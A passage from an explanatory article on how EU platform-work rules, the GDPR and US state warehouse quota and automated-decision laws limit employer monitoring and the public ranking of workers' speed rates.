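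- They must disclose what they monitor, who receives the data and how the main factors affect automated decisions.
- A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account.
- The staff who oversee automated systems must have the authority to overrule them, and protection from dismissal for doing so.
- Workers can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks.
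- Platforms must give workers a way to communicate with each other privately.

The last of these could support the kind of contact that seemed to protect helpfulness in Granulo's survey. The European Union also gives workers the right to take their ratings to another platform, so a good driver can keep her reputation. If many drivers do this, customers and platforms may become suspicious of those who arrive without a rating. None of these rules forbids a platform from showing workers each other's scores, although it would have to disclose that coworkers receive the data. They also don't protect a packer whose employer isn't a digital labor platform.

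The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, sets the stronger limit on a public ranking. It requires employers to have a legal basis for using personal data and to use no more than they need for a stated purpose. An employer that posts 63 names and rates would have to explain why all the packers need to see them, when a supervisor could coach each packer privately. The French case against Amazon concerned what the company collected and how long it kept the data, so it didn't settle whether coworkers may see each other's rates.

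### What American states restrict

American warehouse laws mostly regulate how demanding a quota can be and what a worker can find out about it. California's AB 701, which took effect in January 2022, requires covered employers to describe each quota to workers in writing. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking required breaks or using the bathroom. A worker who believes a quota has done this can request 90 days of her own speed data.

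New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since June 2023, goes further by letting a worker request both her own speed data and six months of combined data for similar employees at the same site. The law defines combined data as data that can't be linked to any individual, so she can find out whether she is unusually slow without learning who is slower. This resembles the private rate and anonymous range in the redesigned dashboard, but the law doesn't forbid her employer from posting everyone's names and rates.

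Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have also passed warehouse quota laws. Rules on automated management are newer and deal mainly with employment decisions. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act," which would have restricted employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Privacy regulations that California adopted that year require covered businesses, by January 1, 2027, to tell workers when automated technology replaces human judgment in important employment decisions. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to notify workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring, promotion or discipline. An employer could give every notice these rules require and still post a packer's rank on the wall.
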